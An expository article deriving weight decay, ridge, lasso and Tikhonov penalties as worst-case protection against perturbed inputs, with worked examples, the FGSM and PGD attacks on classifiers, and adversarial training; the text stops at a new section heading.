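# Regularisation as robustness: how weight decay, Tikhonov and gradient penalties arise from perturbed inputs

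## Background on penalties, perturbations and norms

Regularisation adds a term to a model's training objective that discourages some solutions, such as those with large weights. It is usually used to keep the model from fitting noise in its training data. The most common term is the sum of the squared weights, which does not depend directly on the inputs. Yet in some linear models, minimising the error plus a penalty on the weights gives exactly the same solution as minimising the error under the most harmful input disturbance within a fixed limit. In neural networks and other nonlinear models, the two methods agree only approximately, and only for small disturbances.

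A calculation with two weights shows most of the link between regularisation and robustness. Explaining it requires some vocabulary from statistics, inverse problems and optimisation, where people arrived at much the same formulas for different reasons.

### Ridge regression and the lasso

A linear model predicts a target as a weighted sum of its inputs. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training examples, $y$ is the vector of targets and $\beta$ is the vector of weights, the residuals are $r = y - X\beta$. A loss turns the residuals into one number to minimise. Least squares uses the sum of their squares, $\|y - X\beta\|_2^2$, and its solution is $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$.

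That inverse makes the fitted weights unreliable when some inputs nearly duplicate others. *Ridge Regression* (Hoerl and Kennard, 1970) shows that if the noise in the targets has variance $\sigma^2$ and $X^\top X$ has eigenvalues $e_i$ (each measures how much the data vary along one direction), the expected squared distance between the fitted and true weights is $\sigma^2 \sum_i 1/e_i$. For two inputs scaled to unit length with a correlation of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so with $\sigma^2 = 1$ the expected squared distance is about 100, compared with 2 for uncorrelated inputs. True weights of ½ and ½ can easily come out as 8 and −7. This is a simple case of overfitting, in which the weights fit noise in the sample and so predict new data less well.

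Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector:

$$\min_\beta \; \|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_2^2, \qquad \hat\beta_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The penalty raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces the error due to noise from about 100 to 1.3. It also shrinks the weights towards zero, which adds a bias. The squared bias is only 0.005 if the true weights are (1, 1), but 1.65 if they are (1, −1), because the data hardly vary in that direction. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive $\lambda$ always gives a smaller expected squared distance from the true weights than least squares, although the best value depends on those unknown weights. Hoerl had suggested the method in 1962. The name "ridge regression" comes from a mathematical resemblance to a way of charting quadratic response functions,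 not from the ridge of $\lambda$s down the diagonal.

The lasso replaces the squared length with the sum of absolute values:

$$\min_\beta \; \|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i|\beta_i|.$$

As Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*, the ridge and lasso penalties both shrink the weights, but the lasso also sets some of them to exactly zero and so selects variables. The square-root lasso has the same penalty as the lasso but uses $\|y - X\beta\|_2$ instead of its square. The two versions give the same solutions when $\lambda$ is adjusted to match, which is useful because worst-case arguments tend to produce the unsquared version.

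### Tikhonov's unstable problems

Andrey Tikhonov, a Soviet mathematician, reached the same formula from a different problem. In an inverse problem, one observes an effect $f$ and wants its cause $u$, where $Ku = f$ and the operator $K$ is known. Recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one is an example. Such problems are often ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in $f$ can change the answer enormously. Textbooks usually credit the notion of a well-posed problem to Jacques Hadamard, but *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (Benning and Burger, 2018) points out that he did not clearly state the stability requirement, which matters most here.

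Tikhonov's early answer was to look for solutions only within a compact set (in finite dimensions, a closed and bounded one), where the inverse becomes stable. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) dates this idea of conditional well-posedness to 1943. The penalised form came twenty years later, in Tikhonov's *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (1963), and David Phillips developed a similar approach to integral equations at about the same time. In its simplest form it reads

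$$\min_u \; \tfrac12\|Ku - f\|^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|u\|^2,$$

which is ridge regression with other letters. Suppose a blur leaves coarse features alone and multiplies fine detail by 0.001. Undoing it exactly multiplies any noise in the fine detail by 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the factor drops to about 0.1, while coarse features keep 99% of their size. The fine detail is lost, but it was mostly noise anyway.

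Tikhonov regularisation now refers to a family of penalties. The order-zero penalty is $\|u\|^2$, the squared size of the solution $u$. The order-one penalty, described in *Existence, uniqueness and stability of solutions of generalized Tikhonov-Phillips functionals* (2011), is $\|\nabla u\|^2$, the squared size of the solution's derivative, so it favours smooth solutions. Penalties on how quickly a network's output changes with its input are order-one penalties.

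### Weight decay, and where it parts from a penalty

Neural network researchers usually call the squared penalty weight decay. Strictly, that name belongs to a change in the training step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\alpha$, the learning rate, against the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples. Weight decay also shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction $\kappa$ each time:

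$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,\theta_t - \alpha\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

If we instead add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, the penalty's gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so the ordinary gradient step becomes $(1-\alpha\lambda)\theta_t - \alpha\nabla L(\theta_t)$. The two procedures take identical steps when $\kappa = \alpha\lambda$. Changing the learning rate while keeping $\lambda$ fixed therefore also changes the rate of decay.

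The identity fails for adaptive optimisers. Adam, for example, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales the penalty's gradient too. For two weights of equal size with divisors of 10 and 0.1, the penalty pulls the second towards zero a hundred times harder, whereas direct decay shrinks both by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of $\lambda$ makes the two procedures agree for optimisers that scale weights unequally. Their variant AdamW, which applies the decay outside the rescaling, lowered test error by 15% in relative terms on small-image classification. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) also lists SGD with momentum as an exception. Momentum carries past gradients forward, so the penalty's gradient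 affects many steps, whereas a direct shrinkage acts once. A theorem about squared penalties therefore does not automatically apply to a network trained with AdamW.

### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematical programming that grew quickly from the late 1990s. Stochastic optimisation starts from a probability distribution over what might go wrong. Robust optimisation, as Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) describe it in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, starts from a set of possible disturbances, the uncertainty set, and asks for a solution that copes with every member of it. For regression with an unreliable data matrix the problem takes a min-max form:

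$$\min_\beta \; \max_{\Delta\in\mathcal U} \; \|y - (X+\Delta)\beta\|_2.$$

The inner maximum is the worst-case loss for a given $\beta$, and the outer minimum chooses the $\beta$ that makes this loss smallest. If $\mathcal U$ is too large, the solutions are overly conservative, and some shapes of $\mathcal U$ can make the problem intractable.

The inner maximum is easiest to work with when it has a closed form. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that for one choice of $\mathcal U$ it equals the ordinary loss plus a lasso penalty, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) still teaches the result. But Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) that a worst-case problem and a penalised one coincide only under conditions on both the loss and $\mathcal U$.

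### Norms, dual norms and a score with two weights

Limiting a disturbance requires a measure of its size, usually one of three norms. For a vector $v$, the $\ell_1$ norm $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the $\ell_2$ norm $\|v\|_2$ is its Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm $\|v\|_\infty$ is its largest absolute entry. In an image, an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets every pixel change a little, while an $\ell_1$ limit allows the entire change to fall on one pixel.

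Consider a classifier with weights $w = (3, -4)$ that outputs "yes" when the score $w^\top x$ is positive. The input $x = (1, 0.5)$ has score $3 - 2 = 1$. An opponent may add a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to the input to lower the score.

| Norm that limits δ | Most damaging δ | Fall in score | Radius at which the score reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.14 |
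| $\ell_2$ | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| $\ell_1$ | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The multipliers 7, 5 and 4 are the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms of $w$. Nothing about the example is special. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit each entry of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, so

$$|w^\top\delta| \le \sum_i |w_i||\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

and the opponent attains the bound by moving every input by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. Under an $\ell_2$ limit the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|w^\top\delta| \le \varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which the opponent attains by moving straight against $w$. The general statement uses the dual norm,

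$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta,$$

so that the largest possible change in the score is always $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are each other's duals, and $\ell_2$ is its own.

A penalty without any inputs in it can protect against disturbed inputs because, in a linear model, the harm that a bounded disturbance can do depends on the weights alone. But small weights help only in relation to the score they produce. Dividing both weights by ten makes the score move a tenth as far, but it also divides the score by ten, so the opponent needs exactly the same $\delta$ to change the answer. The effect of a radius $\varepsilon$ also depends on the norm used to measure it. For a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels and weights of equal magnitude, $\|w\|_1$ is 28 times $\|w\|_2$, so an $\ell_\infty$ opponent can do 28 times the damage of an $\ell_2$ opponent with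 the same $\varepsilon$.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that changes too small for people to notice made image classifiers fail. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses much the same definition, a natural-looking input that is very close to a real one but produces a wrong output.

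Szegedy and colleagues also reported an early hint that weight penalties and robustness are connected. They used different amounts of weight decay to train three linear classifiers on handwritten digits, then measured the average distortion per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero.

| Weight decay coefficient | Distortion needed | Test error |
|---|---|---|
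| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20% |

The heaviest penalty more than doubled the distortion an attacker needed, but it also nearly tripled the error on clean digits, a loss of accuracy that is hard to ignore. Three models on one dataset are limited evidence, though the direction of the results is what the two-weight calculation would suggest.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), carries the $\ell_\infty$ attack in the table of norms over to any differentiable model. It uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, and takes a single step:

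$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

For logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation is the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$. Using it on a neural network assumes that the loss is linear over the whole distance $\varepsilon$, which may be a poor assumption. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more nonlinearity along FGSM directions than along random ones.

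Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a curved loss. If a step takes the input outside the allowed set, PGD moves it back inside.

Adversarial training puts such attacks inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem of the kind robust optimisers already used, in a tradition they trace to the statistician Abraham Wald:

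$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, one attacks each training example with PGD and then updates the weights on the perturbed example. The attack may not find the most harmful perturbation, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find much worse perturbations, though such perturbations may still exist.

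### Three meanings of "robust"

Mądry and colleagues want a model that still classifies an input correctly when somebody alters it at test time. Each example gets its own perturbation. The natural measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius.

Xu and colleagues instead consider errors of bounded size in the training data, for instance from a noisy preprocessing step that produced one of the features. They seek a good fit despite a disturbance to the data matrix as a whole. A guarantee about errors in the training matrix is not by itself a guarantee about the next input, though the two are easy to confuse because the mathematics looks much the same as for test-time attacks.

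Robust statistics, an older field, deals with gross errors, meaning a few data points that are wildly wrong. Its usual remedy is a different loss, such as absolute instead of squared error, so that outliers affect the fit less. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts the min-max form of robust optimisation with the min-min form of least trimmed squares, a robust-statistics method that also minimises over possible versions of the data, typically by dropping the points that fit worst. The equivalences between perturbations and penalties concern test-time attacks and bounded errors in the training data. They offer no protection against outliers. Ridge regression, for example, keeps the squared loss, so one extreme target value can still change its weights a lot.

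## Least squares when the whole data matrix may be wrong

Least squares assumes that the inputs in $X$ are exact and all the error is in the targets $y$. Total least squares, the classical alternative, allows errors in both. It finds the smallest correction to $X$ and $y$ that makes the equations hold exactly, so it assumes errors that favour the fit. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, objected that this correction can be much larger than any plausible error. This can happen when $X$ is nearly exact but $y$ is far from any $X\beta$, because total least squares still changes $X$ to fit $y$.

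They proposed to start from known limits on the errors and to minimise the largest residual that those limits permit:

$$\min_\beta \; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\lambda,\;\|e\|_2\le\lambda_y} \; \|(y+e) - (X+\Delta)\beta\|_2.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the error in the data matrix and $e$ is the error in the targets. The radius of the uncertainty set is called $\lambda$ because it turns out to be a penalty weight. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, independently solved much the same problem, and both groups arrived at Tikhonov regularisation. El Ghaoui and Lebret used second-order cone programming, a class of convex optimisation problems with constraints on Euclidean lengths. Their algorithm takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of the data, a standard matrix factorisation. In their view, its advantages over ordinary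 Tikhonov regularisation were an exact bound on the solution's robustness and a rigorous way to compute the regularisation parameter.

### The worst matrix has rank one

The simplest measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm $\|\Delta\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For any vectors $z$ and $\beta$,

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F\le\lambda}\|z+\Delta\beta\|_2 = \|z\|_2 + \lambda\|\beta\|_2.$$

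The left side cannot exceed the right. By the triangle inequality, $\|z+\Delta\beta\|_2 \le \|z\|_2 + \|\Delta\beta\|_2$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each row of $\Delta$ gives $\|\Delta\beta\|_2 \le \|\Delta\|_F\|\beta\|_2$, which is at most $\lambda\|\beta\|_2$.

One particular matrix attains the bound:

$$\Delta^\star = \lambda\,\frac{z\,\beta^\top}{\|z\|_2\|\beta\|_2}.$$

The Frobenius norm of $\Delta^\star$ is $\lambda$, and $\Delta^\star\beta = \lambda\|\beta\|_2\, z/\|z\|_2$. This vector points in the same direction as $z$, so their lengths add. (If $z=0$, any unit vector can replace $z/\|z\|_2$.) Every row of $\Delta^\star$ is a multiple of $\beta$, so the matrix has rank one. In regression, $z$ is the residual $r = y - X\beta$. The perturbed residual is $r - \Delta\beta$, but the minus sign makes no difference because the uncertainty set contains $-\Delta$ whenever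 it contains $\Delta$.

Take $z=(3,4)$, $\beta=(1,2,2)$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The lengths of $z$ and $\beta$ are 5 and 3, so the worst case is $5 + 0.5\times 3 = 6.5$. The matrix responsible is

$$\Delta^\star = \begin{pmatrix}0.10 & 0.20 & 0.20\\ 0.13 & 0.27 & 0.27\end{pmatrix},$$

with entries rounded to two places. It moves $z$ to $(3.9, 5.2)$, whose length is 6.5.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured $\Delta$ by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The set of $\Delta$ with spectral norm at most $\lambda$ is larger than the Frobenius set of the same radius, but the worst case is the same, because the upper bound uses only $\|\Delta\beta\|_2\le\lambda\|\beta\|_2$, which holds for both sets, and both contain $\Delta^\star$. Errors in the targets don't change the best $\beta$. At worst, $e$ also lines up with the residual and adds the constant $\lambda_y$.

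An opponent must know both the residual and the weights to build the worst matrix. A random $\Delta$ with independent entries and the same typical Frobenius norm of 0.5 raises the length of $z$ only from 5 to about 5.07. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) similarly criticises worst-case least squares as a whole for usually performing unsatisfactorily on average.

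The performance lost to such caution varies between problems, though. Bertsimas and colleagues compared three robust methods with an exact probabilistic one for choosing a portfolio of ten assets. On the original data, the exact method reduced the probability of a loss by at most about 2–3% relative to the two better robust methods. After they randomly perturbed the returns by up to 2%, at least one robust method always beat the exact one. The example shows that a worst-case method can do well when errors are random rather than adversarial, although it concerns portfolio choice, not regression.

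### From the radius to the ridge weight

The robust problem is now

$$\min_\beta\;\|y-X\beta\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2,$$

whereas ridge regression squares both norms. To see how the solutions correspond, suppose that neither the residual nor $\beta$ is zero at the minimum. The gradient must then vanish:

$$-\frac{X^\top r}{\|r\|_2}+\lambda\frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|_2}=0.$$

Multiplying by $\|r\|_2$ and substituting $r=y-X\beta$ gives

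$$(X^\top X+\alpha I)\beta = X^\top y,\qquad \alpha=\lambda\,\frac{\|r\|_2}{\|\beta\|_2}.$$

This is the ridge equation with penalty weight $\alpha$, which depends on the data through the residual and the fitted weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues find $\alpha$ by substituting the ridge solution into its formula, which leaves one equation in one unknown. This equation has at most one positive root, which bisection finds quickly. They call the method "automatic regularization" because the user supplies an error bound and the algorithm computes the penalty weight.

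The robust solution can depend on data that do not affect the least squares solution, as a regression with one input and two training examples shows. Let the inputs be 1 and 0 and the targets 4 and $s$, with no intercept. Least squares gives $\beta=4$ for every $s$, because the second input is zero and the model therefore predicts zero there whatever $\beta$ is. The robust solution is $\beta = 4 - s\lambda/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ until it reaches zero.

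| Radius λ | β when s = 3 | Ridge weight α | β when s = 1 | Ridge weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.06 | 0.31 | 3.69 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 3.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0 | none | 2.67 | 0.50 |

At a radius of 0.6, the ridge weight for the poorly explained targets must be more than five times as large as for the others. So a statement such as "ridge with weight 0.5 protects against input errors of size 0.5" has no basis. The radius that a ridge fit protects against is $\lambda=\alpha\|\beta\|_2/\|r\|_2$, which we can compute only after fitting.

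The zero in the table shows another difference from ridge regression, which gives $\beta=0$ at a finite weight only if least squares already does. The robust solution is exactly zero once $\lambda\ge\|X^\top y\|_2/\|y\|_2$, which is 0.8 for targets of 4 and 3. At that radius, an allowed error can change the input column from $(1,0)$ to $(0.36,-0.48)$, which is perpendicular to the targets and therefore useless for predicting them.

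The robust solution also differs from ridge regression when the model fits the training data perfectly. With $s=0$, it stays at $\beta=4$ for every radius below 1. The unsquared error has a kink at zero, so even a small move away from a perfect fit raises the error in proportion to the move. The squared error is flat there, so ridge regression shrinks the weights for any positive penalty. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved more generally that when least squares fits the data perfectly, its solution remains the robust solution for every radius up to a threshold set by the data.

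Apart from these extremes, the two problems give the same set of solutions as their parameters vary. Someone who chooses the weight by checking predictions on held-out data can therefore use ordinary ridge regression and lose nothing. The distinction matters to someone who knows how large the input errors are and wants to set the penalty directly from that knowledge.

### Bounding each column gives the lasso

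A Frobenius limit gives all the inputs one error budget to share. Often it makes more sense to limit the error in each feature separately, for example when every feature comes from its own instrument. If $\delta_i$ is the $i$th column of $\Delta$, Xu and colleagues required $\|\delta_i\|_2\le c_i$ for each $i$ and proved that

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le c_i}\|y-(X+\Delta)\beta\|_2=\|y-X\beta\|_2+\sum_i c_i|\beta_i|.$$

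The proof uses the same argument. The perturbation $\Delta\beta$ equals $\sum_i\beta_i\delta_i$, so the triangle inequality gives the upper bound. The opponent attains it by choosing each $\delta_i$ parallel to the residual, with the maximum allowed length and the sign that makes the residual longer.

With $z=(3,4)$, $\beta=(1,2,2)$ and every $c_i=0.5$, each column of the worst matrix is $(0.3,0.4)$. The vector becomes $(4.5,6)$, with length $5+0.5\times(1+2+2)=7.5$. This sum is the square-root lasso objective. The result exceeds 6.5 because three columns of length 0.5 together have a Frobenius norm of 0.87, so the opponent can perturb the matrix more. Matching the gradient conditions shows that a square-root lasso with weight $\lambda$ has the same solution as an ordinary lasso with weight $2\lambda\|r\|_2$, provided the residual $r$ is not zero.

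Xu and colleagues also consider other joint limits on the columns of the perturbation. They put the column lengths into a vector and require some norm of that vector to be at most $\lambda$. For the usual norms, the penalty is then $\lambda$ times the dual norm of $\beta$. Limiting the largest column length gives an $\ell_1$ penalty, and limiting the Euclidean norm of the lengths gives the Frobenius set and the $\ell_2$ penalty again. Limiting the sum of the lengths gives an $\ell_\infty$ penalty, because the worst perturbation changes only the column of the feature with the largest weight. The worst case in the example is then 6.

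The penalty weights are easier to interpret in the column version because $c_i$ is the size of a measurement error in feature $i$. Suppose there are 100 training examples and each entry in a column has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. The column's noise then has length about 1, so a sensible $c_i$ is a little larger than 1. A feature with twice the noise should get twice the penalty, whereas the standard lasso penalises all features equally. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing each $c_i$ so that the noise rarely exceeds it. If only the noise's mean and covariance are known, they bound the probability of exceeding $c_i$ with semidefinite programming, another form of convex optimisation.

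Bertsimas and Copenhaver obtain the elastic net, which combines the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties, by adding two perturbations. One has a limit of $\lambda$ on each column and the other a Frobenius limit of $\mu$, and the total penalty is $\lambda\|\beta\|_1+\mu\|\beta\|_2$. (Their preprint states the first limit entry by entry, which permits more damage than $\lambda\|\beta\|_1$.)

### Why column bounds produce zeros

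The corners of the $\ell_1$ ball are the usual explanation for why the lasso sets some coefficients to zero. Xu and colleagues gave another explanation, that the lasso gives a feature no weight if some allowed perturbation would make it irrelevant.

Suppose a set of features $I$ is useful and feature $j$ is outside it. If the projection of column $j$ onto the span of the targets and the features in $I$ has length at most $c_j$, the opponent can remove that projection. The rest of column $j$ is perpendicular to the targets and to every feature in $I$, so putting weight on it can only lengthen the residual. If the same is true of every feature outside $I$, the best response to this perturbation uses only the features in $I$. This solution gives those outside features zero weight, so no other perturbation of their columns can affect its predictions. It is therefore optimal for the full robust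 problem.

The Frobenius bound does not set individual weights to exactly zero in this way, because it limits the total perturbation across all columns rather than the perturbation of each column. If the other weights have Euclidean norm 3 and $\lambda=0.5$, raising an unused feature's weight from 0 to 0.1 adds $0.5\times0.1=0.05$ to the penalty under column bounds, but only $0.5\times(\sqrt{9.01}-3)\approx0.0008$ under the Frobenius bound. Since a very small weight adds almost nothing to the Frobenius penalty, any feature that improves the fit even slightly gets a nonzero weight.

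The robustness argument gives a clear reason for the zeros, and Xu and colleagues extended it to losses other than the Euclidean norm. But for least squares, the condition for a zero weight also follows in one line from the gradient. Weight $j$ stays at zero when $|x_j^\top r|\le c_j\|r\|_2$, where $x_j$ is column $j$, $c_j$ is its error limit, and $r$ is the residual, which already lies in the space spanned by the targets and the useful features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had similar conditions. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* summarises the argument as a preference for the "most stable" features, which is slightly misleading because every column in the standard lasso has the same error limit, so no feature is more stable than another. The features it keeps are those whose relevance is too large for the permitted error to erase.

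Robustness in this sense limits the residual on the training data but does not determine which weights achieve it, so the fitted weights can still change sharply when the data change slightly. Xu and colleagues proved that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot also be algorithmically stable, where stable roughly means that changing one training example has little effect on the predictions. The case of two identical columns suggests why. The lasso can put all the weight on either column with the same worst-case loss, and a tiny change in the data can switch it from one to the other. The predictions then differ on any new input where the two features have different values.

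They also used the robust form to give a new proof that the lasso is consistent, meaning that its prediction error approaches that of the best linear model as the data grow. The worst-case training loss bounds the expected error under every distribution in a family that includes a smoothed version of the training data, which converges to the true distribution if the smoothing fades slowly enough. With $m$ examples, $d$ features and a radius $c_m$ per example, the proof needs $c_m\to0$ while $m\,c_m^{d+1}\to\infty$. For nine features, the radius must shrink more slowly than $m^{-1/10}$, which is still 0.25 at a million examples. Consistency was already known, so the proof is mainly of interest because it might extend to other robust methods.

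### A general theorem and its limits

Bertsimas and Copenhaver separated the ingredients of these proofs. Let the loss $g$ be a seminorm, which is like a norm except that it may be zero for some nonzero vectors, and let the penalty $h$ be any norm. Define the uncertainty set as all matrices $\Delta$ with $g(\Delta\beta)\le\lambda h(\beta)$ for every $\beta$. Then, unless $g$ is zero everywhere,

$$\max_{\Delta}\;g(z+\Delta\beta)=g(z)+\lambda h(\beta).$$

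The upper bound again follows from the triangle inequality. When $g(z)>0$, the perturbation $\Delta^\star=\lambda zv^\top/g(z)$ attains it, where $v$ is a vector with dual norm 1 and $v^\top\beta=h(\beta)$. For the Euclidean norm, $v$ is $\beta/\|\beta\|_2$, which gives the rank-one matrix from before.

One can fairly object that the theorem defines the uncertainty set using the same penalty it then derives. Bertsimas and Copenhaver anticipated this objection for the lasso. They started from the number of nonzero weights, $\|\beta\|_0$, and required $\|\Delta\beta\|_2\le\lambda\|\beta\|_0$ for every $\beta$ of length at most one. Applying this condition to vectors with a single nonzero entry shows that every column of $\Delta$ has length at most $\lambda$, so the set is exactly the one that gives the $\ell_1$ penalty. The sets for the lasso and ridge regression therefore have natural descriptions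 that don't rely on the penalty, but an arbitrary norm $h$ may correspond to errors that nobody has reason to expect.

Fixing the set first and then asking whether any penalty matches it is more informative. Bertsimas and Copenhaver answered this question for the $\ell_p$ losses, $\|r\|_p=(\sum_i|r_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with at least two training examples. In their results, $q^*$ is the dual exponent of $q$, defined by $1/q+1/q^*=1$. The factor $\delta_m(a,b)$ is the largest possible ratio of the $\ell_a$ norm to the $\ell_b$ norm of a nonzero vector with $m$ entries. It equals $m^{1/a-1/b}$ if $a\le b$ and 1 otherwise.

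| Loss | Limit on the perturbation | Penalty in the upper bound | Exact for every residual and β when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminorm $g$ | $g(\Delta\beta)\le\lambda h(\beta)$ for all β | $\lambda h(\beta)$ | always |
| $\ell_p$ | $\ell_q$ norm of the singular values ≤ λ | $\lambda\,\delta_m(p,2)\|\beta\|_2$ | p is 1, 2 or ∞ |
| $\ell_p$ | $\ell_q$ norm of all the entries ≤ λ | $\lambda\,\delta_m(p,q)\|\beta\|_{q^*}$ | p is 1, q or ∞ |
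| $\ell_p$ | $\|\Delta\beta\|_r\le\lambda\|\beta\|_q$ for all β | $\lambda\,\delta_m(p,r)\|\beta\|_q$ | p is 1, r or ∞ |
| $\ell_p$ | $\ell_q$ norm of each row ≤ λ | $\lambda\,m^{1/p}\|\beta\|_{q^*}$ | p is 1 or ∞ |

The last row covers perturbations with a separate limit for each training example, where ordinary least squares ($p=2$) falls outside the exact cases.

The pattern comes from the triangle inequality. For $p$ strictly between 1 and ∞, the norm of the sum of two nonzero vectors equals the sum of their norms only if the vectors point the same way. The opponent must therefore make $\Delta\beta$ as large as possible and align it with the residual, and the shape of the set may not allow both. The condition for equality is weaker for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. In $\ell_1$, for example, equality holds whenever the signs of corresponding entries agree, so the opponent needs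 to match only the residual's signs.

### When no penalty gives the same answer

In the earlier example with $z=(3,4)$ and $\beta=(1,2,2)$, suppose every entry of $\Delta$ can be as large as 0.5. The opponent can then increase each component of $z$ by $0.5\times5=2.5$, which gives $(5.5,6.5)$, a vector of length 8.51. The upper bound from the table is slightly higher, at $5+\sqrt2\times2.5=8.54$. If $z$ is $(5,0)$ instead, its length is still 5, but the worst case falls to 7.91. The increase therefore differs even though the weights and the original loss are the same, so no penalty that depends only on $\beta$ can reproduce it.

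The exact worst case for entrywise errors is

$$\sqrt{\|r\|_2^2+2\lambda\|\beta\|_1\|r\|_1+m\lambda^2\|\beta\|_1^2}.$$

The middle term contains $\|r\|_1$, so the damage depends on how evenly the error is spread over the examples. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the whole expression is at least $\|r\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1$ and at most $\|r\|_2+\sqrt m\,\lambda\|\beta\|_1$. With $m = 10{,}000$ examples, the penalty weight in the upper bound is 100 times the one in the lower bound.

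That gap is often less serious than it sounds. For residuals that look like draws from a normal distribution, $\|r\|_1$ is about $0.8\sqrt m\,\|r\|_2$, so for small $\lambda$ the robust loss is close to a square-root lasso whose weight is $0.8\sqrt m\,\lambda$ rather than the error limit $\lambda$.

Changing the penalty weight cannot always make the penalised solution match the robust one. Suppose three training examples have inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,0)$ and targets 2, 1 and 6. As the weight of an $\ell_1$ penalty grows, the solution moves in a straight line from $(2,0.5)$ to $(0,0)$, so the first coefficient is always four times the second. If each input entry can be wrong by up to $\lambda$, minimising the worst-case loss instead gives a ratio of $(4-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ until both coefficients reach zero. At $\lambda=0.1$ the robust solution is about $(1.46,0.41)$, with a ratio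 of 3.55, so no penalty weight produces it. The difference matters little in this example, because a penalised solution with the same $\ell_1$ norm has a worst-case loss less than 0.01% higher.

In this example the two paths meet only at their ends. For the norm limits in the table, both problems give $\beta=0$ when the radius or penalty weight is large enough, so the paths always share that point. Bertsimas and Copenhaver claim in their preprint that the paths may have no point in common, which cannot be right for these limits. In their one-variable example, they also wrongly give the robust solution as 3/5 at every radius; direct minimisation gives $(3-\lambda)/(5+\lambda^2)$ for radii up to 3. The three-example regression is still enough to show that a robust solution need not lie anywhere on the penalised path.

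Known structure in the errors creates the same difficulty. For example, if every row of the data matrix is a shifted copy of the same signal, the matrix is Toeplitz, meaning that the entries along each diagonal are equal. Errors in the signal keep that pattern. The rank-one matrix $\Delta^\star$ usually doesn't have it, so a ridge penalty then guards against an error that cannot occur. El Ghaoui and Lebret showed that semidefinite programming still solves the robust problem in polynomial time. When the data depend on the unknown errors through ratios of polynomials, they could minimise only an upper bound on the worst case.

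Vandenberghe and Zymnis (2005) provide code for a small textbook example of structured errors. The data matrix has 50 rows and 20 columns, but its error is a combination of only two known matrices. The code computes the robust fit by semidefinite programming, computes the Tikhonov fit separately, and compares their residuals over 100,000 random errors. In the code's comments, the Tikhonov problem has unsquared norms and a weight of 0.1, but the code solves the squared problem with the same weight. The two problems generally have different solutions, as the formula for $\alpha$ shows.

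## Linear models when each example is perturbed separately

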